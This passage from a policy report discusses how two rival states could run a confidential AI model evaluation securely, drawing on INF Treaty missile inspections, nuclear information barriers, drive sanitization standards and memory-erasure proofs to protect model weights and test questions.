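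Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant around the clock. The United States reciprocated by opening a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The first inspectors, 24 Americans and 21 Soviets, arrived on 2 July 1988. In December 2000 the two countries agreed to end the monitoring in May 2001, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000).

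The inspectors' work was repetitive. They watched the gates, measured departing vehicles and walked the fence. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. At Votkinsk, the Americans worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of screens and lived in a compound of about one hectare. They had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, and their hosts often refused. When they did leave, an escort went with them everywhere.

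Military officers led the American inspection team, and a contractor supplied 23 people, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and chefs (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a reissue of his 1993 official history). A and B would need similar support staff at a remote site, as well as the guards.

Harahan also notes that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors at Magna. Each country had people living under the other's control, which gave both a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. A and B would have the same incentive if each hosted the tests of its own models, but not if they shared one site in a third country.

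Watching a gate works for missiles because they are big. At Votkinsk, for example, railcars shorter than 14 metres could leave without a search. But A's model weights would fit on a drive in a guard's pocket, so watching the door would not be enough.

### Getting equipment past the host

The inspectors had to bring their own instruments into a rival's country. The two governments set out the rules in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. For the radiation detectors that inspectors used at missile bases, the procedure was roughly this:

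1. The inspecting country brings three detectors.
2. The host picks one, buys it and has 30 days to study it before deciding whether to accept the type.
3. The host partly dismantles the other two, without damaging them, while the inspectors watch.
4. The inspectors test both to make sure that they still work.
5. The detectors go into sealed containers in a store that needs keys from both countries.
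6. Before each inspection, the inspectors check the containers and the detectors.

If one of the three detectors had contained a hidden recorder, the host would have had a one-in-three chance of taking that detector home, and another chance to find the recorder during the joint examination. But the procedure protected the host better than it protected the inspectors, because a host that owned a detector could practise fooling it.

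Equipment for the permanent posts went through similar checks. The host received an inventory ten days ahead and examined the cargo, and both countries sealed it for the journey. Patrol radios could use only one agreed frequency. The host could watch the installation and demand the removal of anything that could perform functions unrelated to the treaty. Read literally, that rule would exclude almost any general-purpose processor, yet the agreed list included ordinary IBM and Zenith computers. The Soviet Union could probably tolerate these because they stood outside the plant and handled little more than camera pictures and vehicle measurements, whereas evaluation hardware would hold the secrets themselves.

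### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans could have a missile canister opened and look inside eight times a year. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year, these inspections would have given only a 10% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20. The United States therefore wanted to X-ray every missile that left the plant, using CargoScan, a machine big enough for a railcar.

The December agreement limited the machine's image to a band 139 centimetres wide and 32 centimetres longer than the SS-25's second stage. Each pixel represented 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the missiles would span about 28 pixels. Soviet officials marked on the railcar where the beam should start and stop, and attached detectors to show whether it had strayed. If an image showed too much, the Americans had to erase it in front of the Soviet officials and start again.

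Even so, when the Americans declared the machine ready in February 1990, Soviet officials objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. A former American inspector recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials also worried the machine might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design.

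On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides watched it in an inspection building for eight days. On 9 March the Americans had the canister opened and saw what appeared to be an SS-25. The Soviet side then sent the railcar out without a scan, and two more followed that day. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, but the Americans classed the incident as an "ambiguity", not a violation. Delegations from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the scanner effective. Scanning began by the end of March, almost 21 months after the first inspectors had arrived.

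The agreement had specified the X-ray beam in great detail, but the dispute was partly about tape storage and routine procedure. As at Resende, it became serious only after the equipment was in place. Neither A nor B alone should be able to declare a machine ready.

The dispute was also easier to contain because the Americans could open the canister and look inside. A and B can't fall back on this, because nobody from B may look inside A's model.

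### An instrument that reveals only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they check whether a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon. Measuring the plutonium's gamma rays and neutrons well enough to identify it could also reveal how the weapon works. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) explains how an information barrier combines technology and procedures to keep such details from the inspectors while assuring them that the result is genuine. The detector's readings stay inside the machine, and the inspectors see only whether the object passed.

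American laboratories tried two main methods. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, analysed a detailed gamma-ray measurement on a computer with no permanent memory, so the secret readings disappeared when the power went off. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, compared the object's gamma rays with a template recorded from an object that both sides accepted as genuine. The template was secret too, so both sides had to guard it. A's hash serves the same purpose much better, because A can safely publish it.

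The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to let the agency check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the instrument they designed. It would answer three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is there less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, as in weapons?
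- Is the mass above an agreed threshold?

The software was to be stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and the operator could only press a few switches. If anybody opened the machine during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the readings. In an open mode, inspectors could measure a harmless sample and see all the data. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode it was in, which made it harder to rig the machine to work correctly only during tests. A hidden program might still have identified the harmless sample from its readings.

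Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a secret if the inspectors may change the question. With a new mass threshold each time, ten answers could determine a mass between zero and eight kilograms to within about eight grams, so the threshold has to stay fixed.

B's questions pose a similar risk, because B chooses them and A cannot read them. B could write one question that depends on one fact about the model, two that depend on a second, four on a third and so on. Eight facts would take 255 questions, and if the model answered as B expected, the total score would reveal all eight. A would be much safer if the room reported only whether the score was above an agreed limit.

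### Why both sides struggled to trust one machine

The host had to certify that the instrument leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to authenticate its results. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) says that the country where inspectors used the equipment would have to manufacture and certify it. The IAEA would then have depended on a machine built by the state it was checking, and could not have used its normal authentication methods. Shea, who ran the agency's work on the initiative, called this its most challenging task.

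The secrecy also made faults hard to find. American scientists built two prototypes, and Langner and colleagues report that a lot of time went into intermittent problems that occurred only in secure mode, when nobody could see the data. They suggested giving the host private error codes. In an evaluation rack, where both states have secrets, such codes would be risky because they could carry part of B's questions to A or part of A's weights to B. Joint tests with harmless data would be safer.

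The initiative ended in 2002, before the parties had signed a verification agreement. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

The United Kingdom and Norway tried designing the instrument together. They began in 2007 and at first used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium to avoid revealing anything about weapons, according to the UK government. In 2012 they tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that by 2015 the light, battery-powered device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The partners were still working out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a working facility. Joint design helps both sides understand the device, but they still have to check that the one they use matches the design.

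The two countries also rehearsed inspections. In 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a British site that stood in for part of a nuclear weapons complex. The hosts would not explain how the containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work. Safety rules reduced their inspection time, and they left without a full picture of the building. These problems favour a purpose-built neutral site over a room in A's data centre, where A would have other secrets to hide. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, called the whole area scientifically unexplored despite the two countries' efforts.

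### Old processors and the evaluation rack

In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described an information barrier built around the 6502, the 1970s processor in the Apple II computer. The chip's few thousand transistors are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and its makers had no reason to sabotage a weapons inspection decades later.

A GPU has roughly 20 million times as many transistors, and nobody can check a leading-edge chip in the same way. The table shows the other main differences.

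| | Information barrier for plutonium | Evaluation rack |
|---|---|---|
| Whose secrets are inside | The host's | Both states' |
| What the checking side puts in | A few switch settings | 400 questions |
| What comes out | Three yes-or-no answers | A score from 0 to 400 |
| What a thief could get | Clues to a weapon's design | A working copy of the model, or the whole test |

A 6502 processor could not run A's model, but it could compare the answers from three clusters, count the correct ones and switch on a light if the total passed the limit. Both states could then inspect the last machine that handles the result, although this would not stop radio signals from the GPUs behind it.

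### From nuclear inspectors to AI inspectors

In an early comparison, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than the verification problems states have already managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. This is a demanding condition, given how long nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem with much simpler machines.

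Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied inspection rules from 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often. This is only weak support for using guards from A and B in a two-state test, because the figures show what governments chose, not how well it worked. For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate.

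Krawec (2026) assessed 24 IAEA tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. She rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible, but compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as low in feasibility because no central body exists to demand them. Two states could avoid that obstacle by requiring the lists in their own agreement.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to both confirm what is there and judge what a system can do. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap matters more for the experts who would examine the hardware and the evaluation program than for guards who follow a script. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection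 procedures would need constant revision. At Votkinsk, the two sides took almost 21 months to get one X-ray machine working.

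## What happens to the hardware after the test or if the agreement collapses

When a test ends, the evaluation hardware may still hold A's weights and B's questions, so it may be as sensitive as those files. By contrast, X-raying a missile at Votkinsk left only a few images to erase from the scanner. A and B have to agree on how to clear the hardware, where it goes next, and who may wipe it if the agreement collapses during a test.

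### Where the data remains

| Where data may remain | When the power goes off | What makes it hard to clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Data usually fades within seconds | Drivers occupy part of it |
| Main memory | Data usually fades within seconds, but more slowly in the cold | The operating system occupies part of it |
| Solid-state drives | Data stays | Ordinary commands cannot reach the spare blocks |
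| Firmware chips | Data stays | The machine needs the firmware to start |
| Network cards and switches | Some data may stay | They have their own memory and software |
| Logs | Data stays | The states want to keep some of them |

A drive keeps spare blocks to replace worn ones. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage that offers its user only 900, and warns that user data may end up anywhere on such a drive. The hidden 124 gigabytes could hold about two million copies of B's 400 questions.

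Some manufacturers issue a statement of volatility, which lists the parts of a product that keep data. A and B should ask for one before they buy any hardware, and check it against the sets they take apart.

### Clearing, purging and destroying

Sanitization means making data on a device unrecoverable. The usual American guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued its second revision of SP 800-88 in September 2025. In the public draft from July, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three levels:

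- **Clear:** overwrite everything the user can reach. This stops someone who uses the drive's normal connection.
- **Purge:** make recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but leave the device potentially usable.
- **Destroy:** make recovery equally infeasible and the device unusable.

To purge a drive, its owner can use a built-in command that also reaches the spare blocks. But the owner then has to trust that the manufacturer programmed the command correctly, which rivals may be unwilling to do. The final revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) leaves most detailed techniques to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard approved by the organisation purging the drive.

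American rules for classified data are stricter. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a copy of a defence checklist, says that overwriting cannot declassify a drive and allows a cleared drive to be reused only in its original classified environment. The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) relies mainly on physical methods such as burning and disintegration, and requires staff to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris.

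The NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) allowed solid-state devices to be incinerated or ground into particles about two millimetres across. Rival states can check particle size with a sieve, which is much easier than checking a manufacturer's software. But modern flash memory can store more than 10 gigabits per square millimetre, so a flake two millimetres on each side might hold five gigabytes. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising anything but the least sensitive devices. A and B should therefore burn the drives that held B's questions.

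### Why erasing a key does not settle the matter

Cryptographic erasure is much faster. The drive encrypts everything it stores, so erasing the key makes the data unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. This works well against a thief who gets the drive later and never had the key.

B may have copied the key to A's weights during the test. Erasing the original key would then not protect the weights, because B could still decrypt the drive or any other copy of the encrypted file. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend relying on key erasure only when the owner is confident that every copy of the key is gone. They also advise against it if anyone might have stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption.

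A cannot rely on B's promise that no copy remains, since nobody can prove that a copy does not exist somewhere else. Even burning the drive would not prove it. Sanitization protects only against what someone might do with the hardware after the test, so guards and shielding have to prevent copying during it.

### Wiping that the other state can check

A state can at least check that a particular machine no longer holds its data. The method, called a proof of secure erasure, relies on filling the machine's memory so that no room remains for anything else:

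1. Guards disconnect the rack from everything except a checking device.
2. The device fills the rack's memory with unpredictable data.
3. It demands the contents of randomly chosen places.
4. The rack has to return each piece within a time limit.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine with a terabyte of weights still hidden on it has to discard a terabyte of the new data. The time limit prevents it from fetching the missing data from another computer. In Cankaya's sealed room, A would check B's cluster for leftover weights, and B would check A's cluster for leftover questions. If the states shared one machine, they could combine their random numbers, as in the network gateway.

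The time needed to send the data is

*t* = 8*M* / *r*

where *M* is the memory in bytes and *r* the speed of the link in bits per second. For 20 terabytes at 400 gigabits per second, this is 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. Cankaya estimates tens of minutes for the volatile memory of a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and hours for its drives. The two figures are consistent, because a pod with 80 terabytes of memory would take about 27 minutes over the same link.

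Random demands are good at finding large files but not small ones. If a terabyte of weights remains in the rack's 20 terabytes of memory, each demand has a 5% chance of hitting a missing piece, and 100 demands have a 99.4% chance of hitting at least one. B's questions take up only about 60 kilobytes, so B would need about a billion demands to have a 95% chance of catching A keeping them.

The simplest solution is to demand all the data back, a method that *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) traces to Perito and Tsudik. This would take another 400 seconds. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a shorter reply, in which the machine uses a key to calculate a fingerprint of all the data. Sending the key only after the data prevents the machine from calculating the fingerprint early and then discarding data. The published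 security proof for this method is informal, so B might prefer to demand all the data back despite the extra 400 seconds.

The main weakness of older methods for proving that memory has been erased is that another computer could answer in the rack's place, which would make the proof worthless. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols proved secure even with such outside help, provided that communication with the helper is relatively slow.

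This condition is hard to meet in a data centre with fast connections. A server takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory and one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A checking device can in principle detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this. In a guarded room, it would be easier to unplug the cables while both states watch. The parts of a rack still have to be wiped together, because data could otherwise move from one part to another ahead of the wipe.

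The proof also covers only the memory the states know about, so a hidden memory chip could keep a copy of the questions through any number of wipes.

### Amodo's first test

Amodo, the engineering company behind the H200 pilot, has tried a version of this method, which samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes. Its engineers avoided sending all the data over a network. The checking side sends a short seed instead, and the machine uses it to calculate the value for each place in memory:

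*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

Here *L*(*n*) is the value for place *n*, *H* is a hash function, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are places whose values the machine has already calculated. A machine that discards a value must repeat a long series of calculations to get it back. In Amodo's set-up, the main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the assumed time limit of one millisecond, but recovering a value took at least 65,536 hashes.

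This leaves a fairly small margin, since a hidden processor 60% faster than the declared one could beat the limit. A shorter limit would widen the margin, and the engineers expect real delays to be well below a millisecond.

Researchers first tested the wiping method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where they wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached drive. They then took measurements on a machine with H200 GPUs. From these results, they estimate that wiping the volatile memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. This figure corrects the original analysis, which left out part of the security requirement.

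Drives were much slower to fill. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system would take about a day. Amodo plans to try writing to several drives in parallel.

For a small guarded room, sending the random data over a fast link seems better than calculating it on the machine. Amodo had good reason not to send the data for whole racks with drives, since 500 terabytes would take nearly three hours. A and B could avoid most of this problem by buying racks without drives.

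The wiping program itself needs memory, so some memory would stay unwiped. Amodo hopes to keep that part below one gibibyte, which could hold only about 0.1% of a trillion weights but almost 18,000 copies of B's questions. Cutting the power afterwards would clear volatile memory but not a copy in a firmware chip. Amodo has yet to work out how to wipe network switches, how much memory the GPU drivers need, or how long the random demands would take. It has not reported a trial in which somebody tried to hide data from the wipe.

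The method is therefore already promising for A's weights but not for B's questions. The states could make up for this by removing and burning every chip that keeps data without power, if the machine's design allows it.

### Reuse, return, destruction or storage

| Choice | Main advantage | What it could reveal | Evidence of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse on site under seal | The states already know the hardware | Leftovers from one test to a program in the next | Stays on site |
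| Return to one state | The owner gets its equipment back | Leftover secrets, and the other state's methods | The owner can hide or destroy it |
| Joint destruction with witnesses | Nobody can search the hardware later | Almost nothing, if the heat reaches every part | Lost |
| Storage under joint guard | Experts can examine it in a later dispute | Nothing while the guards do their job | Preserved |

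Returning the hardware is the riskiest choice. If B takes its cluster home, its engineers can spend years looking for traces of A's weights in the drives and firmware. They can also study A's seals to learn how A detects tampering, and the sensor settings to learn which signals A thinks it can detect. Even the log of A's random demands might show which parts of the machine A suspected.

If A received B's cluster instead, A could study the processor B trusts most. Each state should therefore bring only equipment it is prepared to lose.

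Between tests, the best choice is to reuse the hardware. This follows the logic of the American checklist, which lets a cleared drive stay in the environment it came from. It also saves the states from checking new hardware for each test. The main danger is that B could hide a program in its next question file to search for data left over from an earlier model. Wiping the hardware before each test, checking the wipe, and then restarting from approved firmware would make this much harder.

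A drive that carries files into the room should never leave it. Otherwise a malicious program from B could copy some of A's weights onto the drive that brought in B's questions. NSA (2019) has a similar rule for its own staff. It generally limits a removable magnetic or solid-state device to one data transfer, partly because the agency's sanitization methods destroy the device.

Destroying hardware makes sense when the programme ends or when a part fails in a way that prevents wiping. Three racks cost about $12 million, so destroying them is affordable once but expensive after every test. A and B should each sign a certificate listing the serial number of every part, the method used and the names of the people who checked the result. NIST's draft includes a sample form.

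Destroying the racks would destroy any evidence of tampering, such as a hidden transmitter or altered chip. Before destroying them, the states could store the hardware for an agreed period, perhaps 60 days, so that either could demand an examination. Storing it longer makes little sense, because a year of full guarding could cost $8.8 million, almost as much as new racks.

### The right to wipe without permission

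All these choices assume that A and B are still cooperating. If the host's police break in, or A's soldiers seize a room in A's own data centre, there will be no time to get both states' signatures. Each state may therefore want the right to wipe the machine without the other's consent.

A right to wipe the machine unilaterally is easier to accept than it sounds, because the two states would lose only the test. Physically destroying the machine costs $12 million and ends testing for months. A and B should therefore let either state wipe the machine but require both to approve its destruction.

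Hurried destruction is also unreliable. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that shooting a hole through a storage device may leave parts of it readable in an advanced laboratory. The NSA's routine manual does not cover emergencies, which have a separate instruction. If the rack has no drives, a guard could erase the keys, start overwriting the memory and then cut the power, so explosives or incendiaries would not have to be kept near the people on duty.

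A state that expects a result it won't like could abuse the right to wipe the hardware, just as it could abuse the right to halt a run. An outsider who wants to wreck the agreement could also shake the building until a sensor triggers the wipe.

Automatic triggers involve a choice between false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose two independent sensors each give a false alarm in 2% of tests and miss 5% of real attacks:

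| What triggers the wipe | Tests lost to false alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 4% | 0.25% |
| Both sensors together | 0.04% | 9.75% |

Either sensor alone should be enough to trigger a wipe, because the theft of a leading model would be much worse than losing one test in 25 to false alarms. For anything that destroys hardware, it is better to require both sensors to trigger.

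The states can make abusing the wipe less rewarding by agreeing to run a new test on reserve hardware within, say, two weeks of every wipe. The limit on unexplained halts could also cover wipes. A separate recorder should store the sensor readings and who ordered the wipe, but no part of the questions or answers. The wipe must not erase this record, or the states could not tell sabotage from a false alarm.

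Many agreements end with advance notice. The United States, for example, gave six months' notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty. A and B could agree that as soon as either state gives notice, no new secrets may be brought to the site, and both states have 30 days to wipe and destroy the hardware together.

### Leaving less to seize

The most reliable protection against seizure is to keep little at the facility. When B checks how A uses its models, A has to bring in only the records that match the hashes B has picked. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, one hash covers two prompts and their answers. If one hash covered a month of traffic, A would have to expose a month of work and the facility would have to rerun it.

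A confidential evaluation needs all of A's weights at once, but B can send its questions in batches. If B sends eight batches of 50 and the rack is wiped and checked after each, a raid would expose at most 50 questions. This adds little time, since loading a terabyte of weights over a fast link takes 20 seconds and wiping the rack takes about seven minutes. The rack could also hold no weights or questions overnight. A would keep its encrypted weights on a separate drive under its own guard, and the key in its own country.

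Short stays reduce the risk in a similar way. Suppose the chance of a seizure is 2% a year and A's model is worth $10 billion. A's expected loss is $200 million if the model stays in the room all year, but about $3.8 million if it stays for one week.

This calculation assumes that a seizure is equally likely at any time, which is too optimistic because a host that wants the model will wait until the model arrives. A and B could keep the dates secret from the host and run the machine on dummy files in other weeks, so that its power use and the guards' routine look the same. Neither measure would hide the dates from B, which has to know when to send its questions.
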